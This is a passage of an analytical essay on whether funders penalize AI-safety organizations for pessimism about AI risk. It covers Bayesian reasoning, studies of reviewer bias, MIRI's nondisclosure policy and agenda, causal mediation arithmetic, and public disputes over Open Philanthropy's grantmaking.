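A funder may also use an applicant's estimate of the risk to judge the applicant. Suppose a funder thinks it 50 percent likely that a group is competent, then learns that the group puts the risk above 90 percent. The funder expects 5 percent of competent groups and 20 percent of incompetent ones to report a figure that high. Bayes' rule gives (0.50 × 0.05) / (0.50 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.20), so the funder now thinks it only 20 percent likely that the group is competent. Another funder, who also starts at 50 percent, expects 25 percent of competent groups and 20 percent of incompetent ones to report such a figure. That funder ends at about 56 percent.

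The arithmetic is sound in both cases, so any fault lies in the expected rates. A funder could estimate these rates by taking groups whose competence it had already judged from finished work, preferably using reviewers who didn't know the groups' opinions, and counting how many gave very high estimates of the risk. It could also ask how a group reached its figure. If a group can't name any evidence that would change its mind, the funder has some reason to doubt the group's judgment, whether the figure is 90 percent or 1 percent.

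More often, a funder will probably base the rates on its own view of AI. Suppose competent groups tend to find the truth, so that 60 percent of them report a risk above 90 percent if the danger is extreme and 2 percent do if it isn't. Incompetent groups report such a figure 20 percent of the time in either case. A funder who thinks extreme danger 5 percent likely should expect about 5 percent of competent groups to report such a figure (0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 2), and one who thinks it 40 percent likely should expect about 25 percent. These are the rates in the example, so the two funders' disagreement about AI could be enough to make them disagree about the group's competence. A funder who thinks extreme danger 90 percent likely would raise its estimate that the group is competent from 50 to 73 percent after such a report.

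Using a belief about AI in this way isn't yet circular. People reasonably doubt a stranger who reports something they have good reason to think is false. But the same report should also change the funder's belief about AI. In the example, 40 percent of all groups would report a risk above 90 percent if the danger were extreme, and 11 percent would if it weren't. The skeptical funder should therefore raise its estimate of the chance of extreme danger from 5 to 16 percent while lowering its opinion of the group.

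A funder that believes the risk is low reasons in a circle if it concludes from that belief that a group is incompetent, and then ignores the group's arguments about the risk because it considers the group incompetent. An alarmed funder can make the same mistake by trusting a group because the group is frightened, and then citing the group's fear as confirmation that the risk is high.

Belief bias is the tendency to judge a logical argument less valid when one disbelieves its conclusion. *Belief bias and representation in assessing the Bayesian rationality of others* raises the possibility that something similar happens when people evaluate another person's probability judgments. If so, a funder who doubts a group's 90 percent estimate may judge the reasoning behind it to be worse than it is, even after checking it.

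A funder can also count the same evidence twice. The skeptical funder thinks an incompetent group is four times as likely as a competent one to report extreme risk. If it applies that ratio once to the group's leaders and again when it marks their papers, its estimate of the probability that the group is competent falls from 50 percent to about 6, when the evidence justified only a fall to 20. Good papers, judged on their own merits, raise the estimate. If a competent group is nine times as likely to produce them, the skeptical funder's estimate rises from 20 to 69 percent and the other funder's from 56 to 92. When an organization gives reviewers little to read, funders rely more on the estimates they made before reading.

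Funders' views of the risk can also affect how sure they need to be that a group is competent before they fund it. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, gives a standard rule for such thresholds, which divides the harm of a false positive (here, funding a weak group) by the combined harms of a false positive and a false negative (missing a good one). A funder who thinks funding a weak group is three times as bad as missing a good one should require 3 / (3 + 1), or 75 percent. A funder with the opposite priorities, as someone who expects catastrophe may well have, should require only 25 percent. If both thought a group was 56 percent likely to be competent, only the second would fund it. MacCoun points out that such a difference can justify different yes-or-no decisions but not different ratings of the same evidence.

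### Agreement and judged quality

Experiments on reviewers offer evidence that their ratings of the same work change with their beliefs. For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent a manuscript to 75 guest reviewers of a journal that promoted behaviorist psychology and received 67 reviews. The manuscript described an invented experiment on whether children who receive rewards for an activity lose interest in it when the rewards stop. Behaviorists, whose methods relied on rewards, generally denied that this happens. Every reviewer saw the same introduction and methods, but Mahoney randomly varied the rest. Some saw results that favored the behaviorist view, others saw the same graph with two labels switched so that the results contradicted it, and the rest saw mixed results or none.

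| Average rating, from 0 to 6 | Results favored the reviewers' view | Results went against it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Methodology | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Presentation of the data | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Recommendation on publication | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The manuscript also contained an accidental contradiction. The methods section described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, and the table showed twelve children. About 71 percent of the reviewers given unwelcome results noticed this, but only 25 percent of those given welcome results did. Agreement therefore seems to have made reviewers less careful as well as more generous. A funder who shares an applicant's alarm could overlook a gap in a proof for the same reason.

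The groups had only about 13 reviewers each. The difference in methodology ratings was statistically significant when Mahoney compared the two groups in the table, but not when he tested all five together. Reviewers also barely agreed with one another on methodology (0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement), although they had guessed 0.69. A harsh review may therefore reflect the choice of reviewer as much as any shared prejudice. Mahoney also found a correlation of 0.94 between methodology ratings and publication recommendations. He suggested that a general impression might influence each rating, which would make it hard for funders to keep their judgments apart by scoring them separately.

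In the first of two tests reported in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) gave advanced science graduate students weak or strong beliefs about fictitious issues, then showed them research of high or low quality. The students rated studies that agreed with their new beliefs as better, and the effect was larger for strong beliefs. Because Koehler had supplied the beliefs, the students' previous knowledge of the subject can't explain the result.

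His second study used people with real commitments. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), he sent materials to 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics, and 38 percent of the parapsychologists and 30 percent of the skeptics replied. They evaluated an invented telepathy experiment with good or bad methods and positive or negative results. Both camps favored the results they already believed. The effect was larger among the skeptics, though only marginally significant. Because so few people replied, those who did may have had stronger feelings than those who didn't.

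Koehler found that prior beliefs affected general judgments, such as relevance and overall methodological quality, more than specific ones, such as whether the randomization was adequate. This suggests that a funder's beliefs about AI would affect their overall impression of an organization's research more than their check of one proof.

Koehler also argued that the effect may be partly rational. A study that contradicts something well established is more likely than usual to contain a hidden flaw, just as the skeptical funder thought a surprising estimate more likely to come from an incompetent group. His paper also gives arguments against this defense. MacCoun adds that much of the experimental evidence points to bias in how people weigh the evidence itself, which prior beliefs don't excuse. A reviewer has good reason to search a surprising paper more thoroughly for hidden flaws, but not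 to rate identical visible methods differently, or to overlook an impossible sample size because the conclusion is welcome.

Later research supports a smaller or more conditional effect. MacCoun concluded that people with extreme attitudes reliably rate studies higher when they agree with the results, but that researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect among moderates. This is some reason to expect the effect in arguments about AI catastrophe, where many participants have held settled positions for years. He also describes work by Charles Lord and colleagues, who removed the effect by asking people how they would have rated the study if its results had been the opposite. Asking people to be unbiased didn't work.

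Many studies of peer review test something slightly different, a preference for positive findings over null ones. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarizes a trial with 210 reviewers for two orthopedic journals. They gave higher methods scores to a paper with a positive main finding than to an otherwise identical version with no difference between treatments, and they found more errors in the second version. Reviewers may simply find null results dull. *Nudging accurate scientific communication* separates this preference from a preference for results that fit one's beliefs. Its participants preferred experiments with positive results by 0.37 points even when they thought the hypothesis equally likely to be true or false, and the preference grew by 0.29 points for each step up a five-step scale of belief. By these figures, people who firmly disbelieved the hypothesis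 would slightly prefer negative results.

A more recent preregistered field experiment, in which researchers submitted dummy papers, found a modest preference for significant results, according to Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results*. The few earlier studies of similar design had generally found a larger one. Experience may also reduce bias. In *How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data*, 623 biology researchers read scatterplots identical except for their labels. They tended to see a stronger relationship where they expected one, but this effect was weaker among the most experienced. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* argues more broadly that researchers have exaggerated the evidence for harmful biases, often by using artificial experiments and poorly justified standards of error.

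None of these experiments involved AI grants, and the comparison is closer for some kinds of research than others. A theorem about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements doesn't make catastrophe seem more or less likely, so a reviewer of MIRI's 2016 papers had no alarming result to accept or reject. Any bias would have had to come from what the reviewer knew about MIRI. Experiments on whether AI systems deceive their trainers and policy research that recommends a halt are more like Mahoney's manuscript, because their findings could support one side of the dispute. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* lists political views, prior beliefs and theoretical loyalties among the things that make peer reviewers more favorable to findings they agree with.

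A funder's view of the risk could also make it more lenient toward everyone in the field. *Scientists' Evaluations of Research* reports experiments in which medical faculty and research psychologists read short accounts of flawed studies. The accounts were identical except that some concerned an important topic, such as heart disease, and others a less important one, such as heartburn. Participants were more likely to overlook the flaws and more willing to recommend publication when the topic was important. A funder who thinks AI may kill everyone could easily judge safety research in the same way, and be most lenient toward the research it considers most relevant. That leniency would help an organization alarmed about AI only if it worked on problems the funder considers important.

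Rejected organizations have their own reasons to misjudge their reviews. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), researchers rated the reviews of their own papers and scored those recommending acceptance about 1.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than those recommending rejection. The bias remained when the experimenters compared matched pairs of reviews. These researchers had nothing to gain from their ratings, but a rejected organization does, so its complaint that a reviewer was hostile to its view of AI needs the same caution as a funder's assurance that the review was fair.

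## Nondisclosure, unusual agendas and thin publication: confounders or consequences of pessimism

An organization can lose a grant because of how it works, even when the funder has no opinion about its estimate of AI risk. Pessimistic organizations have often kept results private, pursued research that few outsiders could assess, or published little. MIRI did all three at some point, and its staff and donors wrote about the reasons and the effects.

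Nondisclosure, unusual agendas and thin publication may be consequences of pessimism. A group may hide its results because it expects disaster, then lose funding because nobody can see them. Or these habits and the pessimism may share a cause, such as founders who distrust outsiders. The grant record looks the same in both cases, but pessimism caused the loss of funding only in the first.

### Nondisclosure

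In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, explained that results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. He wrote that he was describing how he thought about the decision, not offering an argument that should persuade everyone.

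One of Soares's reasons came directly from MIRI's view of the danger. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was likely to cause a catastrophe, especially if developers built it with brute-force methods that nobody could interpret. MIRI was therefore in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time away from research.

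MIRI also worried that its insights might help others build more capable AI. Soares compared two mathematical discoveries. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound to show how large the rounding error might be. It doesn't make calculations faster, so MIRI could safely publish a similar discovery about AI. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph, but the people who developed machine learning relied on it. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which sort of discovery it would make, so Soares favored long delays before releasing anything.

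The worry about helping others build more capable systems depends on when AGI will arrive as well as on how dangerous it is. If existing methods were about to produce AGI, nobody would have time to use MIRI's ideas to build such systems, and secrecy would matter less. MIRI's staff disagreed about the timing, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon. This worry would therefore give a group certain of imminent catastrophe less reason to hide its work than a group that was unsure.

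Other reasons for nondisclosure had little to do with pessimism. Researchers reported that they avoided ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. Soares did not compare what they produced in open and closed settings. He also thought outsiders gained little from MIRI's early work. He likened it to physicist Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed their contents into a few equations.

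Soares expected the nondisclosure policy to make fundraising harder, because prospective donors would see less of MIRI's work. Drawbacks like this had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, but it now seemed workable, partly because money had become less of a constraint. MIRI's fundraising success was therefore one cause of its secrecy, which complicates any claim that funders turned MIRI down because it was secretive.

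MIRI lost at least one donor over the policy. Larks, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, published reviews that weighed the output of AI safety organizations against the resources they had used, and relied on them to decide where to donate. Larks had given to MIRI for many years and thought its work groundbreaking, but declined to give again a month after the announcement, saying it was impossible to do so in good faith when MIRI disclosed so little. Larks also cited MIRI's large budget and reserves.

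Larks regarded AI safety as the most important issue facing mankind, so this refusal was not a reaction against alarm about AI. The refusal is unusually clear evidence that secrecy alone can lose an organization a donation. But it was one private donor's decision, and Open Philanthropy made further grants to MIRI in 2019 and 2020.

Larks saw a dilemma for donors, because funding secret research on trust invites charlatans, but refusing to fund it gives researchers a financial reason to reveal dangerous results. A group that stays silent might be withholding something valuable, but it might also have produced nothing, enjoy imagining that it has exciting secrets, or be hiding misconduct. Larks suggested that large donors could read the secret research and vouch for it to smaller ones, but saw no sign that MIRI had arranged this.

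Some readers thought Larks was too strict. One doubted that the policy had changed much, because few outsiders had checked MIRI's work even when it was open. Another replied that a favorable review of MIRI's work on logical induction had led Open Philanthropy to increase its support. A MIRI-funded researcher argued that donors could fairly judge an organization by its public output without ruling it out for also having private output. By that standard, a secretive group could still win support, but only if it published enough to justify its whole budget.

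Secrecy and pessimism don't always go together. OpenAI, which was building the kind of system MIRI feared, at first planned to publish all its research and later became much more selective. Soares compared MIRI's nondisclosure policy to the "stealth mode" of startups, which keep their products quiet for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. In 2016, when Open Philanthropy remarked on MIRI's unusually high estimate of the danger, MIRI was still publishing its proofs.

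### Unusual agendas

Much of the work in MIRI's Agent Foundations program came to focus on embedded agency, the study of reasoners that are part of the world they reason about. Standard theories of decision-making treat the reasoner as outside the problem, as a chess player is outside the board.

In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Scott Garrabrant divided the institute's work into five categories. One of them, embedded world-models, is about modeling a large physical environment that has no sharp boundary between the reasoner and everything else. Suppose a robot plans repairs to the building that houses its own computer. A complete model of the building would include the computer, which contains the model, and so on without end, so the robot has to use a simplified model of itself. The category also includes ontological crises, in which a reasoner's picture of the world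 changes and its goals no longer fit. If the robot's instructions mention solid walls, and it then learns that walls are mostly empty space, it has to work out what the instructions now require.

MIRI's researchers chose such problems because of what they expected from AI. They argued in their original agenda, announced in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, that early theoretical work would make it easier to design smarter-than-human systems that serve human interests. By 2018 Soares had explicitly connected this choice to pessimism. He thought an AGI built on the same principles as current systems would be too opaque to make safe, even if those systems became much more robust.

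He illustrated the problem with evolution, which selected genes for spreading themselves and produced people who use birth control. Training might likewise select an AI for one goal and produce a system that pursues another. In its new program, MIRI therefore looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by adjusting their internal numbers in many small steps. The researchers wanted a foundation that people could understand from the start.

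Pessimism seems to be only part of the reason for MIRI's unusual agenda. *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017) attributes the new directions to recent changes in MIRI's view of the strategic situation. However, MIRI had wanted to branch out since 2015 and had been waiting until it could support a larger team, so money again made the choice possible.

Taste may also have produced both MIRI's agenda and its pessimism. Soares described the staff as sharing a taste for getting the foundations of things right. Many had studied physics, and the programmers tended to like formal logic. Such people might choose mathematical theory however dangerous they thought AI was. They might also find neural networks more alarming than others do, because they are uncomfortable relying on anything they can't understand exactly.

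An unusual agenda can lower a funder's assessment for reasons unrelated to the applicant's estimate of the risk. Qualified reviewers may be hard to find, as Open Philanthropy discovered with the paper on reflective reasoning. The signs of progress may also be unfamiliar. Soares wanted "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without talking nonsense. For example, a ten-year-old may puzzle over how eight plus infinity can still be infinity until they learn the mathematics. Soares admitted that the evidence for deconfusion at MIRI was mostly abstract argument, with few demonstrations, and guessed that most outsiders would see no practical use in the work.

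A funder can follow the argument and still discount it. Daniel Dewey, who had studied the agenda for Open Philanthropy, later estimated around a 10 percent chance that this kind of research would be very helpful. Such a judgment about relevance could be enough to explain why a funder who agreed with MIRI about the level of danger would refuse a grant or make only a small one.

An unusual agenda can also help an applicant. Larks wrote in an earlier review that MIRI was making a long-shot bet on its own view of the strategic situation, but was "basically irreplaceable" if that view was right. Suppose a conventional project is worth 10 units and has an 80 percent chance of happening without the grant. Paying for it adds only 2 units on average. An odd project worth 4 units, with a 10 percent chance of happening anyway, adds 3.6. A funder who compares what each grant adds would prefer the odd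 project, even while considering the conventional one much more valuable.

Researchers outside pessimistic organizations have also studied idealized reasoners. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at about 10 percent over the next century. In 2020 one of the institute's researchers and a co-author proved that an agent guaranteed to eventually find the best strategy must try everything, and so will eventually fall into any trap its environment contains. This was only a small part of the institute's work, but the result shows that an interest in such theory doesn't require MIRI's level of alarm.

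### Thin publication

A group can publish little without being secretive. It may be new or slow, or prefer research to writing. Soares wrote in 2018 that he was not putting much time into papers. He also knew of no venue in AI that would welcome a paper whose message was that its authors had become slightly less confused. A clarified idea usually sounds obvious, so it rarely looks like an impressive result. He apologized that his own academic papers had poorly explained what he had been confused about.

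Pessimism contributed to MIRI's thin publication record in two ways. MIRI was in a hurry, and it left persuading other researchers to others because most work motivated by AI safety already seemed to aim at outreach. A less hurried organization with the same ideas might have spent another year rewriting them for journals. But any group doing this kind of research would have had trouble finding a suitable venue.

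Funders who compare output with budget will automatically mark down a group that publishes little. MIRI spent $3.75 million in 2018, and Larks found that it had published almost nothing that year apart from a few items such as an accessible series of posts on embedded agency. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small group that studies several kinds of disaster, spent $140,000 that year, and Larks considered its volume of work remarkable. Counting papers is a crude way to compare the two groups, since they did quite different research, but papers were what an outsider could count.

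A funder assessing a group that publishes nothing has to decide whether the group is withholding its progress or making none. Suppose the funder thinks a group is 60 percent likely to be productive, and that among open groups, 90 percent of productive ones and 20 percent of unproductive ones publish a good paper in a given year. If an open group publishes a good paper that year, the estimate rises to 87 percent, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 16 percent.

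A year without a good paper is much less informative when the group is secretive. If 10 percent of productive secretive groups publish a good paper in a given year and 5 percent of unproductive ones do, a year without one barely changes the estimated chance that the group is productive, leaving it at 59 percent. But a funder that requires 75 percent will still refuse. A good paper would raise the estimate to 75 percent, but even a productive secretive group publishes one only one year in ten. Secrecy therefore leaves the group little chance of meeting the funder's requirement, even though it doesn't lower the funder's opinion of the group.

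The funder might think worse of a group for choosing secrecy if unproductive groups are more attracted to it. If they are twice as likely as productive groups to adopt it, the decision lowers the funder's estimate that the group is productive from 60 to 43 percent, before the group has gone a year without publishing. This is a numerical version of Larks's worry about charlatans, although an unproductive group may be sincere.

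In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research directions it had launched in 2017 had been disappointing, and it began to wind them down. Most of its engineering staff left. Larks had given MIRI little credit for the secret program and so barely changed opinion. Donors couldn't have known in 2018 how the research would turn out, but on MIRI's own account the undisclosed work had not produced a breakthrough.

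MIRI had already reported in 2019 that progress was slower than expected. Larks gave the admission little weight, believing that such reports mostly reflect how much an organization likes to promote itself. Another reader found it reassuring, because a group trying to mislead donors would be unlikely to volunteer bad news. Candid progress reports let a secretive group show how it is doing without revealing its findings, but a funder still needs some reason to trust them.

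Whether MIRI published little depends on the period and the measure. One analysis of citations from 2016 to 2020 ranked it third in technical AI safety, although that count includes papers from before its nondisclosure policy. In 2019 MIRI researchers and colleagues at Oxford and OpenAI wrote an influential paper on how training can produce a system with goals of its own. *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal in its field, accepted a MIRI paper on decision theory, which a funder who looked only at machine learning conferences would miss.

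An organization can also publish little for reasons unrelated to pessimism. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge produced few papers in its first years. Its executive director explained that most of its postdoctoral researchers had started only in mid-2016 and that finished papers began to appear during 2017.

### Confounders and mediators

A mediator is a factor through which one thing affects another. A confounder influences both the estimate an organization gives and its chance of a grant, which creates a link between them. The difference is easiest to see with arrows. An arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first would change the second, and "secrecy" stands for all the habits described above.

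- Secrecy as a mediator: pessimism → secrecy → fewer grants.
- Temperament as a confounder: founders' temperament → pessimism, and founders' temperament → secrecy → fewer grants.

The first diagram has a path from pessimism to fewer grants. The second has no such path, but pessimistic groups still win fewer grants because the founders who tend to be pessimistic also tend to be secretive.

Secrecy could be a confounder if it makes a group more pessimistic. Researchers who talk mainly to one another hear fewer objections to their forecasts. Larks suspected in 2019 that secrecy had deepened MIRI's isolation from academic philosophers, whose work its researchers had misunderstood in places. Isolation could have had a similar effect on MIRI's views about risk, but MIRI's leaders were pessimists long before 2018, so secrecy can't explain where their pessimism came from.

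MIRI's own account supports parts of both diagrams. The hurry Soares described fits the first, and the taste for foundations fits the second, at least for the choice of agenda. MIRI had also been guarded for years before the policy. It decided against publishing at least one idea in 2010 and checked logical induction for danger before releasing it. That could reflect a lasting temperament, but the institute's fear of AI was just as long-standing, so the timing doesn't help distinguish the two explanations.

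The total effect of pessimism is the whole change in funding that it causes. The indirect effect is the part that passes through secrecy, and the direct effect is the rest. To calculate them, let f(p, s) be the chance of a grant, where p is 1 for a pessimistic group and 0 for a moderate one, and s is 1 for a secretive group and 0 for one that publishes. Let q(p) be the chance that a group with outlook p is secretive.

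- Total effect = [q(1) × f(1,1) + (1 − q(1)) × f(1,0)] − [q(0) × f(0,1) + (1 − q(0)) × f(0,0)]
- Direct effect = q(0) × [f(1,1) − f(0,1)] + (1 − q(0)) × [f(1,0) − f(0,0)]
- Indirect effect = [q(1) − q(0)] × [f(0,1) − f(0,0)]

The direct effect compares pessimists with moderates while holding secrecy at the moderates' rate. The indirect effect comes from changing only the rate of secrecy. The two add up to the total effect if secrecy hurts pessimists' and moderates' applications equally. If the funder forgives secrecy in moderates but not in pessimists, the remainder is due to the combination of pessimism and secrecy.

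These formulas assume that q and f describe what would happen if someone changed a group's outlook and nothing else about it. Rates copied from a grant database may not measure this.

### A funder that ignores risk estimates

Suppose a funder ignores applicants' estimates of the risk and backs 60 percent of the groups that publish and 20 percent of the secretive ones. A quarter of moderate groups are secretive, as are three-quarters of pessimistic ones. If 100 groups of each kind apply, the funder backs 50 moderate groups and 30 pessimistic ones.

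| Groups | Number | Funded | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, publishing | 75 | 45 | 60% |
| Moderate, secretive | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| All moderates | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Pessimistic, publishing | 25 | 15 | 60% |
| Pessimistic, secretive | 75 | 15 | 20% |
| All pessimists | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The pessimists do worse by 20 percentage points overall, but groups of equal secrecy do equally well whatever their view of AI.

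Now suppose that pessimism causes secrecy and that nothing else links the two. If all 100 moderate groups became pessimists, 50 of the 75 that publish would go secret (assuming that none moved the other way), and each one's chance of a grant would fall from 60 to 20 percent. A 40-point drop for half the groups lowers the average by 20 points, which is the whole gap. The direct effect of pessimism is zero and its indirect effect, through secrecy, is −20 points. Becoming pessimistic therefore lowers a group's chance of a grant on average, although the funder does not react to the pessimism itself.

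If founders' temperament causes both pessimism and nondisclosure, the table stays the same but the effect of pessimism changes. Founders who are guarded by nature are more likely to expect the worst of AI, and they also keep their results private. Persuading an open founder with moderate views that AI is deadly would not make that founder guarded, so the group would keep publishing and its chance of a grant would stay at 60 percent. The total effect of pessimism on that chance would therefore be zero.

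The truth could easily lie between these cases. If pessimism raised the share of secretive groups only from 25 to 50 percent, and temperament accounted for the rest of the difference, pessimism would cause an average loss of 10 points (25 percent × 40 points). How much of the gap each cause explains can't be determined from the database.

### Whether the funder reacts and whether alarm costs money

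Comparing groups of equal secrecy shows whether the funder reacts to pessimism itself. In the table the funder does not, under either diagram. The comparison can't show whether pessimism reduces funding overall, because it removes the losses that pessimism causes by making groups secretive. An analyst who controlled for secrecy would report that pessimism had no effect on funding, which is wrong if pessimism caused the secrecy.

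Even the narrower question can be answered reliably only if no unrecorded factor affects both secrecy and the grant. Suppose another funder knows which groups are strong and funds all of those and no others, ignoring both secrecy and alarm. Half the moderates and half the pessimists are strong. Among the moderates, half the weak groups and none of the strong ones hide their work. Among the pessimists, all the weak groups and half the strong ones do.

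| Groups | Number | Strong, and so funded | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, publishing | 75 | 50 | 67% |
| Moderate, secretive | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Pessimistic, publishing | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| Pessimistic, secretive | 75 | 25 | 33% |

Pessimistic and moderate groups each win grants half the time, so pessimism doesn't hurt a group's chances overall. But among groups of equal secrecy, the pessimists lead by 33 percentage points, which makes the funder seem to reward pessimism. This happens because a moderate group hides only weak work, while a pessimistic group may hide strong work out of fear. Holding secrecy constant therefore compares groups that differ in strength. An analyst would also need to measure strength, which is hardest to do for the groups that hide their work.

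A claim about incentives needs the total effect. People who worry that funders discourage alarm usually mean that founders have a financial reason to hold milder views, or at least to express them. In the first diagram, secrecy depends on what a group believes, so a founder who privately expected catastrophe but told newspapers that the risk was small would still hide the results and still have a 20 percent chance of a grant. The funder in the example gives that founder no reason to soften the public message, but it does lower the chance of a grant for founders who hold the belief and act on it by hiding results.

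Pessimistic founders could raise their chances from 20 to 60 percent by publishing, but those who share Soares's fear of helping others build dangerous systems would be acting against that belief. A funder can reduce this disadvantage by offering to read results in confidence, as Open Philanthropy did in 2016 when two of its reviewers heard about logical induction in person. Secretive groups with good results could then show them without publishing, and groups without results could no longer cite secrecy as the reason they had nothing to show.

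The funder's choices would shape the field even if temperament explained the whole gap and no founder could gain by changing their opinion. The example began with equal numbers of moderates and pessimists, but after one round of grants, 50 moderate groups and 30 pessimistic ones have money to continue.

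## What funders say about why they refuse

In late 2024 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy tried to correct what he saw as misconceptions about its grants to reduce catastrophic risks. He wrote that Open Philanthropy declined the vast majority of opportunities it came across, for many different reasons, and that outsiders could not infer the reason from a refusal. He said most of the guesses he had seen or heard were wrong. He also wrote that funding someone did not mean Open Philanthropy endorsed all of their work or plans.

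Muehlhauser was in a much better position to know than the people guessing, but he worked for the funder and didn't say which guesses were wrong. His claim could also be true even if the funder penalized applicants for alarm about AI risk. Suppose a funder refuses eight of every ten ordinary applicants on the merits. Ten pessimistic organizations apply, and it refuses all of them, eight on the merits and two because it dislikes their alarm. An observer who blames alarm for all ten refusals is wrong about eight of them, but the funder has still refused both organizations it would otherwise have supported.

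Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, had offered a more general explanation earlier that year. Lightcone operates LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. Habryka argued that anyone who wanted money from Open Philanthropy for work on the long-term future could not seem like a reputational risk to it, which meant showing good judgment in public, avoiding weird or controversial statements and staying away from anything Moskovitz disliked. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would never state these conditions, but that people who missed the hint would get less and less money.

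Habryka warned that he was speculating about motives people had reason to disguise. He was quite confident about the broad trends but thought he was more likely to be wrong about this than about subjects with clearer evidence. He also had a stake, because Lightcone had lost Open Philanthropy's support.

His conditions don't mention the probability of catastrophe, although a funder could easily consider a 90 percent estimate weird or controversial. He came closest to claiming that funders penalize alarm when he discussed the AI company Anthropic. He thought a grantee could safely mix praise and criticism of Anthropic, but would take a slight risk by telling the company that it was harming the world or should stop.

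Muehlhauser disagreed. He wrote that several grantees regularly criticized the leading AI companies in official statements and that he wished more people did. When readers doubted that grantees did this, he posted examples a colleague had collected. Two came from journalists at a publication Open Philanthropy had never funded, and he withdrew those after Habryka questioned one. The remaining examples show that criticism alone didn't disqualify a grantee, but they don't include anyone who lost a grant because of it.

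One commenter, though more comfortable than Habryka with political caution, said they had seen Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain people who wanted to explain the risks of AI plainly to policymakers. The commenter expected Open Philanthropy to answer that those people were too inexperienced and might do damage. Both accounts could be true of the same refusal, since a funder might sincerely doubt a messenger's competence partly because the message is so blunt. The commenter named no cases and thought the behavior had become less severe over time.

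### Reasons unrelated to research quality or risk

The exchange brought out several other reasons why an organization might go without a grant.

Party politics was the most contentious subject. Habryka believed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work even slightly right of center, because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party. Another commenter pointed to the Horizon Fellowship, an Open Philanthropy grantee that places fellows in both Democratic and Republican congressional offices. Habryka agreed that bipartisan groups could get money, but expected Horizon to be in danger of losing its funding if people came to associate it with the right.

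In his own post, Muehlhauser wrote that his team regularly recommended right-of-center projects "to several funders". A reader noticed that he hadn't named Good Ventures and asked whether the omission was significant. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had described itself to Open Philanthropy as probably not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He called the boundaries fuzzy and far from Habryka's account of them, and said his team had more trouble finding promising right-of-center projects than finding money for them. His original statement was accurate but left out Good Ventures' position, which a conservative applicant would most want to know.

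Conflicts of interest can prevent a grant even when the funder has not refused one. Habryka listed the Alignment Research Center among the organizations that Open Philanthropy no longer funded. Its founder, Paul Christiano, had been one of the advisors who reviewed MIRI's work in 2016. Habryka explained that the center and METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, had mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money to limit such conflicts. Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy had funded the center before and would do so again, depending on how much more money the center could use.

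Staff time also limits what a funder can consider. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy very often passed on work it considered good because it was the wrong organization to fund that work or had other priorities that quarter. One commenter wrote that Open Philanthropy's website listed only two people who made technical AI safety grants, so its failure to fund a given group might reflect its staff size more than its opinions. Habryka put its technical spending at roughly $50 million a year and agreed that people often overlooked how limited its technical grantmaking was.

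The donor and the people who recommend grants may also want different things. Habryka said that Good Ventures used to accept almost every recommendation, so outsiders could read a refusal as Open Philanthropy's own judgment. By late 2024 he thought this no longer held. He estimated that Good Ventures still supplied at least 95 percent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, and that other donors declined most of the grants it recommended to them. Muehlhauser rejected the 95 percent figure, particularly for his own team. He agreed that other donors declined most recommendations, but said the projects often found money because his team approached several donors. Neither published the grant totals that would have settled the question.

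Habryka also suspected that the donor's preferences affected the staff's judgments. Open Philanthropy had to stay aligned with Good Ventures, so he expected its cost-effectiveness estimates to be least accurate where Good Ventures had strong opinions about reputation. If he was right, a program officer might sincerely give an organization a low research-quality score because of the donor's preferences. Muehlhauser replied that staff often disagreed about which AI grants to recommend, which suggests that they didn't simply adopt one view.

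### Good Ventures withdraws from some areas

In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding certain areas within its broader programs. It said these areas accounted for less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one program. It explained that rapid expansion had overextended its leaders, who now wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies that they had time for and felt "more bought in" on. The foundation emphasized that it had made the decision itself, without Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the affected grantees' work. It acknowledged that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities for impact.

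The notice didn't list the areas. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, gave one example of an area Good Ventures would not enter, which was research on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Readers worked out others, including the welfare of wild animals, farmed insects and shrimp. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, lost a major source of support for its work on those animals.

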